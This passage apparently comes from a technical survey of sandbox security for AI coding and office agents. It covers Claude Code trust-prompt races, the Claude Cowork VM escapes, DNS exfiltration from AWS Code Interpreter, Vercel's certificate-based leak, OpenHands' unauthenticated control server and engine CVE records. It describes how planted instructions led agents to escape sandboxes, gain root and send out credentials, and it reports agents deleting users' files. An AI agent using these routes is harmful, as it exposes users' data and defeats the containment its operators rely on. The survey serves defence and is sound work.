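A malicious settings file can also arrive in a downloaded repository. Coding agents try to guard against this by asking whether the user trusts a folder before they work in it. In Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, a project's code could run before the user had answered. Rashidi confirmed the details of this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in the US vulnerability database, where it has a CVSS score of 8.8. It applied only when someone started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is the situation the trust prompt is meant to cover.

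Rashidi classifies the Claude Code flaw as a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which an attacker exploits the gap between a program's safety check and the action that follows. The runc attacks were races too, but in Claude Code the action came before the check had finished, so the attacker didn't need to time anything.

Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository includes a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so the hook ran before the developer could refuse. In each case, Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code ignore the project's settings until the user had accepted.

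Another flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious repository send out data, including the user's Anthropic API key, before the user had confirmed trust. Rashidi gives it a score of 7.5 and lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. This fix came in a later version than the fix for the previous flaw, which suggests that developers have to check everything an agent does at startup, because delaying one action until the user confirms trust doesn't delay the others.

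Even a well-timed question has limited value, because a developer who wants to work on a project will usually say yes. The answer also covers only the files as they were at that moment, not a hook that the agent writes an hour later.

### The dispute over Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic ran the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer rather than rely on their approval for protection. In July 2026 two security companies published attacks on this design. Anthropic had declined to treat the first as a security issue and closed the report of the second as "informative". One attack starts inside the sandbox and the other outside it, and Anthropic's best-known reply addresses only one of them.

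Armadin reported the first, which affected Windows. A service on the host sends commands to the virtual machine and accepts requests only from programs digitally signed by Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin loaded its own code into Anthropic's signed program to pass this check. The service then did not check two settings in the request. One let a command run as any user in the virtual machine, including root, and the other turned off the limits on network access.

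Armadin reported this on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that it didn't qualify as a vulnerability because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

That is a good reply to the claim of an escape, because Cowork's sandbox is meant to protect the host computer from code inside the virtual machine, and Armadin's attacker starts on the host. The attack did break out of a restricted session, but it reached the rest of the virtual machine, not the host.

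The flaw can still cause harm, because an intruder with a foothold on an office computer can hide in the virtual machine, where security software on the host can't see. Anthropic acknowledges this blind spot and offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but says they don't replace live monitoring. Armadin also found that the service relied on each program to stay within its own session. It advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, the application that includes it.

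A flaw can also receive a CVE even if exploiting it requires running code locally. Rapid7 (2026) lists CVE-2026-7574, which affects Cowork on macOS. Cowork didn't verify the contents of its virtual machine's disk image at the time of use, so a program already running under the user's account could alter the image and have Cowork start it. Rapid7 recommends upgrading Claude Desktop to a version later than 1.2278.0. The entry doesn't link to an Anthropic advisory, so it doesn't show that Anthropic itself has been inconsistent.

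The second attack, SharedRoot, came from Accomplish AI on 23 July and began inside the virtual machine on macOS. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's file system and relied on the guest kernel to restrict that access to root. The researchers connected one folder and sent the agent a short message. Without triggering a permission request, the agent used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become root. It could then read and change files across the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials.

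Anthropic's reply to Armadin would not work here. The attack requires only code running inside the sandbox, which the sandbox exists to contain, so it is an escape by any reasonable definition.

It also removed the main advantage of a virtual machine, because an attacker who took over the guest kernel got the user's files without breaking the virtual machine monitor or the host kernel. Anthropic had said that in Cowork's original design, the guest could access only the selected workspace and a settings folder. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, this was true only as long as nobody became root in the guest.

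TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. Updating the guest kernel would stop this attack, but the next flaw of the same type would allow the same escape. The researchers propose a more durable fix, which is to share only the folders that the user has connected, or at least to make the shared files read-only. An attacker with root access in the virtual machine would then gain little.

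Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were exposed because they ran Cowork locally. The figure does not measure how many were attacked.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic didn't fix the shared file system directly. It has since moved most of Cowork off users' computers, and its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default. Existing desktop installations can still run local sessions, but on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks that users started before 6 October 2026.

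A cloud session has no shared file system with the Mac, so it requests files through the Claude desktop application, which checks each request and allows access only to connected folders. This gives the session much narrower access than a shared file system would, but the user's protection now depends on the application on the host checking paths correctly, which Semantic Kernel's download function failed to do. Companies also have to accept that Anthropic's servers process the files the agent opens.

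Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson from its own incidents. It found that standard components such as gVisor and the virtual machine software held up, but the code its engineers had written around them failed.

### Isolating tools from one another

Each fix so far closes one route. Researchers have also proposed more general designs, which restrict either how planted text reaches a powerful tool or when the agent's changes take effect.

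*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. In most agents, all tools share one model and one memory, so an email with planted instructions can lead the model to take documents from the user's cloud drive. IsolateGPT gives each third-party app its own model instance and memory. A trusted central program, the hub, sends the user's request to the right app. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, it must request it through the hub in a fixed format, with the user's permission.

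In a comparison with a version of the same system without isolation, IsolateGPT completed the same tasks and blocked the attacks tested, which included attempts by one app to steal another's data or change its behaviour. It added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of the test requests. The rest had larger slowdowns, mainly because isolation adds steps to each request.

IsolateGPT would help against text that an attacker plants through one app to target another. It would have helped less against CVE-2026-25592, because Semantic Kernel's code-running tool and its download function belonged to the same plugin. Wu and colleagues also assume that the system hosting the apps is trustworthy, and the download function was part of that system. Their design makes a faulty helper function harder to reach but doesn't fix the fault.

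### Staging an agent's file changes

To study the damage that agents do to files, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software problems, so the sample shows what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

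Most of the harm was accidental. The model took a wrong action in 130 reports, such as deleting files it was supposed to rename, while prompt injection contributed to only 21. Among the incidents and attacks, 42% caused harm outside the project folder. The loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the report showed whether the user could recover.

Sandboxes contributed to the problems in 41 of the 290 reports. Some were too strict and blocked test suites or builds, and repeated offers to rerun commands without the sandbox encouraged users to turn it off. Others were too loose and let an agent destroy any file it was allowed to change.

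YoloFS is a Linux file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command changed and undo it. Users can set rules for access to sensitive files as the agent works, without writing a full policy first.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. In 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions for the user.

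Staging is well suited to the problem of workspace files because if an agent writes a malicious hook, it stays in a list of pending changes, and programs that read the original files don't act on it. The user still has to spot the hook, perhaps among hundreds of legitimate edits. An attacker would try to make the change look like part of the task, and the agents missed three of the 11 side effects in that situation. People who approve commands without reading them may well accept file changes the same way, although one review at the end is less tiring than dozens of interruptions.

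YoloFS and IsolateGPT can't be ranked against each other because their developers ran different tests. Rashidi found that this is typical, and that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with rival access controls on a shared benchmark.

YoloFS also covers only files. Zhong and colleagues leave other interfaces, such as network services, to separate protections, so users would still need a rule to block an agent's requests to Docker. Undoing a change doesn't help with stolen data. YoloFS can refuse access to a credential, but once an agent has read one and sent it out, the owner has to replace it.

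## Network leaks and exposed control servers in remote sandboxes

Unlike a sandbox on a developer's laptop, a remote sandbox doesn't have to protect the laptop's files, but it is useless without a network. The framework must send it commands and collect the results, and the code inside often needs to download packages or fetch data. Each of these connections crosses the sandbox's boundary, and the isolation engine doesn't decide which ones to allow. A mistake in handling outgoing connections can leak private data, which counts as a sandbox escape even if the attacker never touches the host. An outsider can also get into the sandbox through a mistake in how it receives commands.

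Package downloads need a fairly open network just before untrusted code runs. Vercel, a cloud hosting company that sells a remote sandbox, lets developers change the network rules while the sandbox is running. A developer can allow full internet access to install packages, close it before running untrusted code, and reopen it to send out results once a user approves. Installation is the weak point because a package can run its own code while it is being installed. The safest approach is to add secrets and private data to the sandbox only after closing the network.

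### What an egress filter can inspect

An egress filter is a rule that limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. The strictest filters block every address, as in Anthropic's code execution tool. Agents that need some outside services usually get an allowlist.

To open a web page, a program first looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. The program connects to that address and, if the connection is encrypted, states which site it wants. The server answers with that site's certificate, a digital document that proves its identity. Only then does the program send its request, in encrypted form. A filter can intervene at any of these steps:

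| What the filter checks | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The domain lookup | The name the program is looking up | Connections made directly to an address, without a lookup |
| The numerical address | The machine that will receive the connection | Which of the sites on that machine the program wants |
| The site name sent when an encrypted connection opens | The site the program claims to want | Whether the claim is true, and what the program sends |
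| The decrypted request | Everything the program sends | What the recipient does with it |

Vercel's sandbox filters traffic mainly by site name and blocks any site the developer hasn't listed. It falls back on IP addresses for older systems and unencrypted connections. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the allowlist also applies to domain lookups.

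Reading the request itself is harder because it is encrypted, so the filter has to impersonate the destination. Cloudflare (2026) creates a temporary issuer of certificates, called a certificate authority, for each sandbox. If programs in the sandbox accept that authority, the filter can present a certificate for any site, decrypt the request, check it and make its own connection to the real site. Vercel's filter can also inspect a request's path and method, so a developer could let an agent read from a code repository but not write to it. However, the filter handles every password and private document that passes through it, which makes it another target for attackers.

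Even decrypting all traffic doesn't show where data will end up. If the allowlist includes a site where anyone can upload files, such as a public package registry, code in the sandbox can upload stolen data there for the attacker to collect. Blocking uploads closes that route, but any message an attacker can observe can carry information, even a domain lookup.

### The domain-lookup leak in Amazon's Code Interpreter

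Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Code Interpreter, a sandbox for generated code, in its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access, and VPC mode connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer configures. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names.

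Code in a sandbox can leak data through DNS lookups. When a DNS server doesn't know a name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that the sandboxed code puts in the name it looks up, and can send instructions back in the answer. The cloud provider's own DNS service relays these messages, so the sandbox never connects directly to the attacker's machine.

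BeyondTrust used DNS lookups alone to give an outside operator interactive control of a sandbox. In its demonstration, instructions planted in a CSV file led the model to write the malicious code. A compromised package could have had the same effect, and Code Interpreter included more than 270 from third parties.

The harm depended on what the sandbox had permission to read. AWS assigns these permissions through a role. The default role in the AgentCore starter toolkit could read every file in the customer's S3 storage and every password in its secrets manager, and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. BeyondTrust's researchers used the sandbox's role to read test files containing invented customer records and keys, then sent them out through lookups. With a narrow role, an attacker would have got little beyond the data already in the sandbox.

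BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it within days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December, AWS decided to change its description of Sandbox mode instead of fixing the problem. AWS rated the flaw 7.5 on the CVSS scale and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

After rating the flaw, AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups because code needs them to reach S3. That doesn't explain why the sandbox could also look up other domains. Filtering lookups by the same allowlist as connections, as Vercel does, allows the necessary lookups while preventing most leaks, because queries about an approved domain go to servers that the attacker normally doesn't control.

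BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the technique on 15 April. By then, Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, had also published findings on the same kind of leak, which it had begun reporting to AWS in November.

AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation, but Gebala argues in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that this mode still leaked DNS lookups after Unit 42's disclosure. Gebala develops a tool for auditing cloud accounts, so he has an interest in such findings. However, his claim is consistent with BeyondTrust's advice that customers in VPC mode should also set up a DNS firewall to block lookups of malicious domains. Customers who only switched to VPC mode may have had less protection than they thought.

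### Certificate checks and the Vercel Sandbox filter

Data can still leak when lookups are filtered if an approved server passes it on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports on an attack of this kind that the security startup AIR published on 12 October. Code in Vercel Sandbox sends a specially made certificate to a server on the allowlist. The certificate causes that server to send a request containing data from the sandbox to the attacker's server.

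The likely reason is that a certificate can contain web addresses for looking up more information about it, such as whether the issuer has revoked it. A server that automatically contacts those addresses sends a request to a destination chosen by whoever made the certificate. This is server-side request forgery against the approved server. If that is the mechanism, the attack works only when the allowlist includes at least one server that checks certificates this way.

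The approved server would then be partly at fault. But customers bought the filter to contain their data, and Vercel's documentation page *Sandbox firewall* describes it as a critical tool for preventing data theft.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, told Smalley that Vercel had said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. No fix existed when the article appeared, and Vercel hadn't responded to Smalley, so this account is AIR's alone. AIR had found no evidence of attacks but couldn't rule them out, partly because the flaw seemed to be old. A customer would have trouble spotting an attack because the sandbox contacts only servers the customer has approved.

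Vercel might be able to decrypt these connections and refuse to forward certificates from sandboxed programs. That would break the few programs that use a certificate to log in, and it would block only certificates sent in the exchange that opens the connection, not those sent as ordinary data. Customers can shorten their allowlists now, and can keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox so that a leak exposes less.

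### Filters that add credentials to requests

Anthropic's hosted agents use a vault and a proxy to keep credentials out of the sandbox, and some egress filters now do something similar. In Vercel's and Cloudflare's designs, code in the sandbox sends a request without a key, and the filter adds the key as the request leaves. An attacker inside the sandbox can still misuse the service while the sandbox is running, but can't steal the key.

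The rule that decides which destinations receive a key then needs as much protection as the key. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents in isolated environments, had a flaw in that rule (CVE-2026-136998). According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker recorded the approved domains when a developer first approved a kit, an add-on for an agent, but didn't check the destinations again on later runs. Whoever controlled a third-party kit could release an update that redirected requests to their own server, and Docker would add the developer's key without asking again. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* confirms that the attacker received the real key.

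The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker's security logs didn't record that it had added a key, so the requests looked legitimate. Version 0.43.0 introduced the flaw, and version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, fixes it. Developers should also review the approvals they have given and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity.

### OpenHands' exposed control server

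Commands travel in the opposite direction, into the sandbox. A control server exists to accept instructions from outside and carry them out. Missing authentication is a familiar flaw in framework servers, but in a control server it lets an attacker run code without exploiting a second flaw.

The Software Agent SDK from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, lets developers build their own agents. Its control server, the Agent Server, runs commands and reads and writes files in the agent's workspace. According to the OpenHands documentation page *Agent Server Package*, the server starts without authentication by default. The page tells developers to accept connections only from the same machine, or else to set a key and restrict access with a firewall or private network. It also warns them never to put an unauthenticated server on a public network.

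The SDK's own launchers didn't follow this advice. CVE-2026-112346 concerns the code that starts the server inside Docker or Apptainer, a container system common on research computers. The launchers could expose the server on all of the host's network interfaces without requiring authentication, so an attacker needed only to reach the right port. The attacker could be anyone on the same Wi-Fi network if the host was a laptop, or anyone on the internet if it was a cloud machine with an open firewall.

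De Villa (2026) summarises the advisory, GHSA-rp7h-crm7-h5qj, in *Agent Containment Watch*. The advisory appeared on 26 October and gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. ChatGPT wrote the summary, so its finer details need confirmation, but the main point is consistent with the default in OpenHands' documentation. An attacker could run commands as root in the sandbox, change files in the mounted workspace and retrieve stored credentials.

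The container still separates this attacker from most of the host, but not from mounted folders, which the host and container share. An attacker who alters a project file in a mounted folder can wait for an editor or build tool on the host to run it, as in the Cursor escapes.

The server also stores keys for language models and other secrets with its conversations, and these can be valuable to an attacker. OpenHands lets operators set an encryption key to protect these secrets. Encryption helps if someone copies the stored files, but probably much less if an attacker controls the running server, which has to decrypt the secrets to use them.

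OpenHands released version 1.52.0 on 5 October, three weeks before the advisory. In this version, the ports that Docker opens are reachable only from the host. De Villa also cites an independent review of 27 October, which found that the Apptainer launcher hadn't changed and that an empty list of keys could still turn authentication off. The Apptainer finding is plausible because Apptainer containers normally share the host's network, so there is no separate Docker port to restrict. Operators should upgrade, set a key, and check from another machine that the server refuses connections. The key is necessary even if the server accepts only local connections. In AutoJack, for example, a web page reached a service that trusted connections from its own machine.

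De Villa's summary, dated 29 October, found no reported exploitation.

OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a design in which a program inside the developer's sandbox connects out to OpenAI, receives commands over that connection and returns the results. Because the program doesn't wait for incoming connections, someone scanning the network finds no open port to attack. The sandbox must be able to reach OpenAI and needs a restricted key to identify itself. The developer also has to trust OpenAI's side of the connection, because whoever controls it can run commands in the sandbox.

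### Why an isolation engine's rating doesn't cover these flaws

AgentCore's Code Interpreter and Vercel Sandbox both run code in Firecracker microVMs, which are among the stronger forms of isolation available. BeyondTrust praised AWS for this choice and said some competitors offered much less. BeyondTrust's attack did not break out of the microVM. Code in the guest sent an ordinary DNS lookup through its virtual network card and AWS's network delivered it, which would have happened even if Firecracker had no flaws.

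Changing the engine wouldn't have protected OpenHands users either. If the launchers had started a microVM with the same open control server, an attacker could still have sent commands to the server and changed any files the microVM shared with the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks on control servers from their comparison of five sandbox products, so E2B's good results cover its engine and guest but not the service that manages them.

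Vendors' descriptions can hide this distinction. OpenHands says its Docker sandbox provides "complete isolation from the host system", which is close to AWS's original claim for Sandbox mode. Vercel was more precise in the rules of a bug bounty that had a $1 million reward pool and closed on 1 September 2026. It listed the network boundary separately from the microVM and invited researchers to reach unauthorised destinations, steal data or retrieve credentials without breaking the virtual machine. AIR's attack falls into that category. AIR thinks the flaw is old, so it was probably there while the contest was open.

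Customers can run some of the same checks themselves. From inside the sandbox, they can look up a domain they own that isn't on the allowlist and see whether the query reaches their DNS server. They can also try to connect to the control server from a different machine without a key. These tests wouldn't have found AIR's attack, but they would have revealed the problems in AgentCore and OpenHands.

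## How mature this software is compared with established infrastructure

The leaks in Amazon's and Vercel's sandboxes came through newer software around an older component that worked as designed. A few cases can't show whether this is typical, and "maturity" is too vague to measure directly. It has at least six parts that researchers can look at separately:

- the kinds of flaw that people still find
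- how soon developers release a fix
- how soon the fix reaches the people who run the software
- how thoroughly anyone tests the software
- how old it is
- how much a working exploit is worth

On most of these measures, isolation engines such as runc and gVisor resemble established infrastructure. The sandbox products built on them vary widely in maturity. Agent frameworks look less mature than the engines, but there is less evidence about them.

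### Eleven flaws in five isolation engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched six sources of vulnerability records for flaws in the engines behind their five sandbox products. They found 11 CVEs for the 24 months to 20 May 2026, compared with about 3,500 for the Linux kernel.

| Engine | CVEs | What the flaws allowed |
|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | Four escapes, one of them limited |
| gVisor | 3 | Two information leaks and one gain of privileges inside the sandbox |
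| Firecracker | 2 | One possible escape and one file overwrite by a user of the host |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | One possible escape and one leak of host data |
| libkrun | 0 | None recorded |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not classified |

The 300-fold gap in recorded flaws between the kernel and the engines reflects more than code quality. The kernel is vastly larger, and its developers issue their own CVE numbers, usually after a fix has shipped and for almost any bug that might affect security. The kernel's counts for past months also keep growing. The count for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks.

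A large count can therefore reflect scrutiny and careful record-keeping as much as poor code. Even between engines, the ranking depends on whether CVEs are counted in total or per line of code, and neither measure accounts for how closely people examined each engine. Firecracker had half as many CVEs as runc but almost twice as many per line, because it has about 85,000 lines of code to runc's 310,000.

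All four runc flaws let code escape the container, as did 13 of the 16 in the project's history. None of gVisor's three flaws let code out of the sandbox. The three runc flaws from November 2025 resembled at least three earlier ones that also involved procfs, so this type of mistake has recurred even though the project is almost 11 years old.

libkrun's zero is the least informative number in the table. It could mean that the code has no serious flaws, that nobody has searched hard for them, or that the developers fixed some without requesting CVEs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the second explanation is the most likely. libkrun has about 2,100 stars on GitHub, compared with Firecracker's 34,200, and they found neither a public fuzzer for it nor an academic study of its security. They left it out of their ranking. Someone who chose microsandbox because its engine has a clean record would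 be treating missing evidence as good news.

### Fixes on the day of disclosure

The engines' maintainers nearly always have a fix ready when they announce a flaw. They did for all five of Firecracker's CVEs, all three of Cloud Hypervisor's and 15 of runc's 16. The fix for the other runc flaw took 26 days. It was an old flaw that had come back, so the details were already public.

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers withhold the announcement until a fix is ready, so the delay between announcement and fix is zero by design. The figure shows that researchers and maintainers cooperate well, but it doesn't measure how long the maintainers took to fix a flaw after the first report, when an attacker might have found it too.

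Google handles gVisor differently, releasing the fix long before it assigns a CVE. For four recent flaws, the gap was between 165 and 458 days. Operators who install every new release had the fix before attackers could read about the flaw, but those who upgrade only after an advisory had no warning for months, like the self-hosting users of Cloudflare's software.

### Old engines inside current products

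Longer delays come after the fix is released. A sandbox product usually pins its engine to a specific version, so its users stay exposed until the developers change the pin or the users override it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the engines usually had same-day fixes, while the products ranged from fully up to date to more than a year behind, and they consider this their most important result for operators.

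Three of the five products were up to date in May 2026. gVisor is both engine and product, so it has no pinned engine version to update. Microsandbox adopted a new version of libkrun every one to three months. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, got a patched runc automatically through Docker. So the strength of a product's isolation did not predict how quickly it received fixes.

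The arrakis sandbox was the furthest behind. Its install script had specified version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor since 4 February 2025 and still did 471 days later, although Cloud Hypervisor had published 12 releases since then. Arrakis therefore lacked the fixes for both of the engine's recent flaws. The fix for CVE-2026-27211, which leaked host data through a disk-image format, was 90 days old, and the fix for CVE-2026-45782, the possible escape, was a week old. Users had therefore been missing a fix for a publicly known flaw for less than 471 days, but that period would have continued without a policy for updating the specified version.

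Arrakis may not be typical of commercial sandboxes. According to AI Engineer's *Arrakis* (2025), a talk listing from a developer conference, a solo founder, Abhishek Bhardwaj, built it and then joined OpenAI to work on agent infrastructure. A project that depends on one person can easily go without updates when that person changes jobs.

The second case, E2B, is less clear than Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest. They report that the default engine for self-hosted E2B was a build of Firecracker 1.14.1 that had not changed in the 399 days since April 2025. The date is probably wrong. Version 1.14.1 was one of the releases that fixed the jailer flaw CVE-2026-1386, and by their account Firecracker releases fixes on the day of the advisory, so this version can't have existed before 2026. They confirmed the default in a README file, but according to *fc-versions*, E2B's guide to releasing new Firecracker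 builds, the default is set in the source code.

The evidence for a shorter delay is stronger. Firecracker 1.14.1 lacks the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the possible escape, and that fix had been available for 44 days when the researchers checked. However, AWS noted that the flaw requires PCI support, so an E2B operator was exposed only if the operator or E2B's setup had turned that support on.

Self-hosting users of E2B also get new Firecracker builds last. The developers first give a new build to some users of the hosted service, then to all of them, and change the default in the public code only when the build has proved stable. This protects most customers from a faulty release but delays updates for anyone who relies on the public default. Customers of the hosted service can't see which version they are running. E2B's *Changelog* (2026) for 14 July mentions patches for known vulnerabilities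 in dependencies and base images, but doesn't name Firecracker.

Developers can have good reasons to keep an old engine. ulziibay-kernel (2026), a developer on another product that uses Cloud Hypervisor, described moving from version 49.0 to 51.1. The newer version blocked certain writes to disk images, which broke the product's disks until the developer changed their setup. Saved state, one of the main attractions of agent sandboxes, also made security updates harder, because instances that customers had paused and saved needed the version that had created them. The final proposal included both versions and kept the old one as the default for new instances.

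Established software also has problems delivering fixes. Ubuntu's maintainers declined to add the November 2025 runc fixes to the standard package for Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, because they judged the changes too intrusive. An earlier runc flaw, CVE-2024-45310, had gone unfixed in that package for more than 625 days. Someone who installed Daytona with Ubuntu's runc instead of Docker's would have had all four flaws.

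A flaw in KVM, which has been part of Linux since 2007, caused similar trouble in July 2026. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users of its cloud platform that a malicious customer could crash a host from inside a virtual machine and, with a working exploit, run code on the host. It recommended turning off nested virtualisation. But Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) explains that the setting had no effect on many machines, and produced no error, because of how they boot. Their operators needed a new kernel, and some may have believed they were already safe.

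Slow delivery of fixes is therefore not unique to AI software. One difference is that Ubuntu publishes its decision on each flaw in each package, including any decision not to fix it, while a customer of a hosted sandbox may have no way to check which engine is running.

### Who runs fuzzers continuously

Continuous fuzzing is much better evidence of thorough testing than a single run, because a fuzzer finds more flaws the longer it runs and developers keep adding code for it to test. gVisor is the only engine in the study with public continuous fuzzing. Its fuzzer, Syzkaller, generates long sequences of system calls, and a public dashboard lists the bugs it finds. gVisor's developers also run Syzkaller briefly before each release and test their seccomp filters separately. The Linux kernel has a similar programme, and Syzkaller has found more than 5,000 bugs, according to a survey of kernel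 fuzzing cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

Other engines have less public testing:

- **runc** has two fuzz tests, which run on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. They cover the reading of user records and of JSON data. Runc's escapes mostly came from a different part of the program, its container setup.
- **Cloud Hypervisor** has 18 fuzz tests, but its automated checks only compile them. One of the 18 covers the disk code that contained CVE-2026-45782, which a researcher found by hand. Running the test might have revealed the flaw earlier, although fuzzers often miss errors that depend on the order in which requests finish.
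- **Firecracker** has no fuzzer in its public code, only a build option that makes it behave predictably for someone else's fuzzer. AWS probably fuzzes it internally, but outsiders can't check.
- **libkrun** has no public fuzzer at all.

No engine in this group has both a virtual machine's isolation and continuous public fuzzing. gVisor has the best public testing but a weaker design than the microVM engines.

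Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined how five recent flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor were found, and saw no sign that a fuzzer had found any of them. This is weak evidence that fuzzing is ineffective. When gVisor's fuzzer catches a bug early, Google may fix it without requesting a CVE, so the flaws with CVEs are disproportionately those the fuzzer missed.

Most published fuzzing of agent frameworks comes from research projects such as AgentFuzz. The number of unknown flaws it found suggests that nobody had tested its target applications this way before. Continuous fuzzing also takes more compute for agents than for engines. Syzkaller can make a huge number of system calls with little compute, whereas a test like AgentFuzz's needs a language model to write the request and usually another to respond to it.

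### Advisories for language-model software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, looked for new kinds of flaw in software that uses language models. They collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that contained terms such as "langchain", "ollama" or "mcp". They read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to identify each one's purpose. Of these, 84 were mainly for running or coordinating language models, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories. This group is broader than agent frameworks because it includes programs that only run models.

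The team found no coding mistake that was specific to language models. The most common were familiar ones:

| Kind of flaw | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Command injection (two related categories) | 41 |
| Code injection | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser) | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |
| SQL injection | 11 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical. In a closer review of 100 of the advisories, 20 involved software that gave a model too much power to act, and 18 involved prompt injection. The two problems often occurred together. The standard categories recorded only the familiar type of flaw, not the new way the model had created to reach it.

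About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected their data. That is poor compared with runc's record, but not compared with open-source software in general. They cite an earlier study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, in which more than half of the vulnerabilities had no fix when they became public. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shifat's team checked later, after some developers had had more time. Still, they suggest that language-model software is about as well maintained as an ordinary Python package, but people give it the access they would normally give to infrastructure.

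### Four frameworks over the same two years

A table like the one for engines is harder to produce for individual frameworks. LangChain has the longest record. *langchain-ai Vulnerabilities*, a page that aggregates public records, lists 40 CVEs since 2023 under the vendor name "langchain-ai", with an average CVSS score of 6.5. A companion page, *langchain Vulnerabilities*, lists 27 under the product name "langchain". The company spreads its software over many packages, so the total depends on which name someone searches for. Both totals exceed the 11 for all five engines, but they cover a longer period.

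Like runc's, LangChain's flaws tend to recur in the same components, such as RecursiveUrlLoader, which collects web pages by following links. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain package* lists a server-side request forgery flaw in the Python version. The JavaScript version later had one too, CVE-2026-26019, and the first fix for it was incomplete. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Langchain/Community package*, the loader checked the first address but followed redirects without checking where they led.

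Path traversal flaws have recurred in LangChain's code for loading saved settings. Versions up to 0.1.10 had one in the loader for chains, which are sequences of processing steps. In 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Anthropic package* listed another in the loaders for chains and agents. It also listed a flaw in a file-search tool, which checked the starting folder but not the files it opened.

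Unsafe deserialization has also recurred. In 2025, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Langchain/Core package* described a flaw that could expose secrets to anyone who controlled the stored data. In 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Classic package* described another in the software for LangSmith, LangChain's companion service. The software rebuilt objects from prompts that strangers had published, without warning developers that the content was untrusted.

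For other frameworks, published research gives only minimum counts. In the 24 months to May 2026, researchers disclosed at least three CVEs in LangGraph, four in CrewAI, two in Semantic Kernel and one in Google's ADK. These ten cover code injection, SQL injection, unsafe deserialization, path traversal, server-side request forgery, missing authentication and a sandbox that weakened without warning. The engines' flaws were mostly subtler, such as race conditions and memory-handling errors. The types of flaw are better evidence about maturity than the totals, because a missing check on a file path is much easier to find and exploit than a race condition inside a virtual machine monitor.

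The known times from report to fix, such as LangGraph's three and 15 weeks, aren't comparable with the engines' fix time of zero days, which is counted from public disclosure. Counted that way, LangGraph would probably do as well as runc, but CrewAI would do worse because its flaws became public before it had fixed them.

Several other problems limit the comparison. Microsoft and Cloudflare fixed serious flaws without issuing CVEs, so CVE counts for their products are too low. Databases also differ in coverage. OSV, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov had planned to use as their main source, returned nothing for four of the five engines. Severity scores for the same flaw can also differ. CVE-2026-27211 is scored 7.2 in GitHub's advisory and 9.1 in the official CVE record, because one score assumes a local attacker and the other assumes an attacker working over a network.

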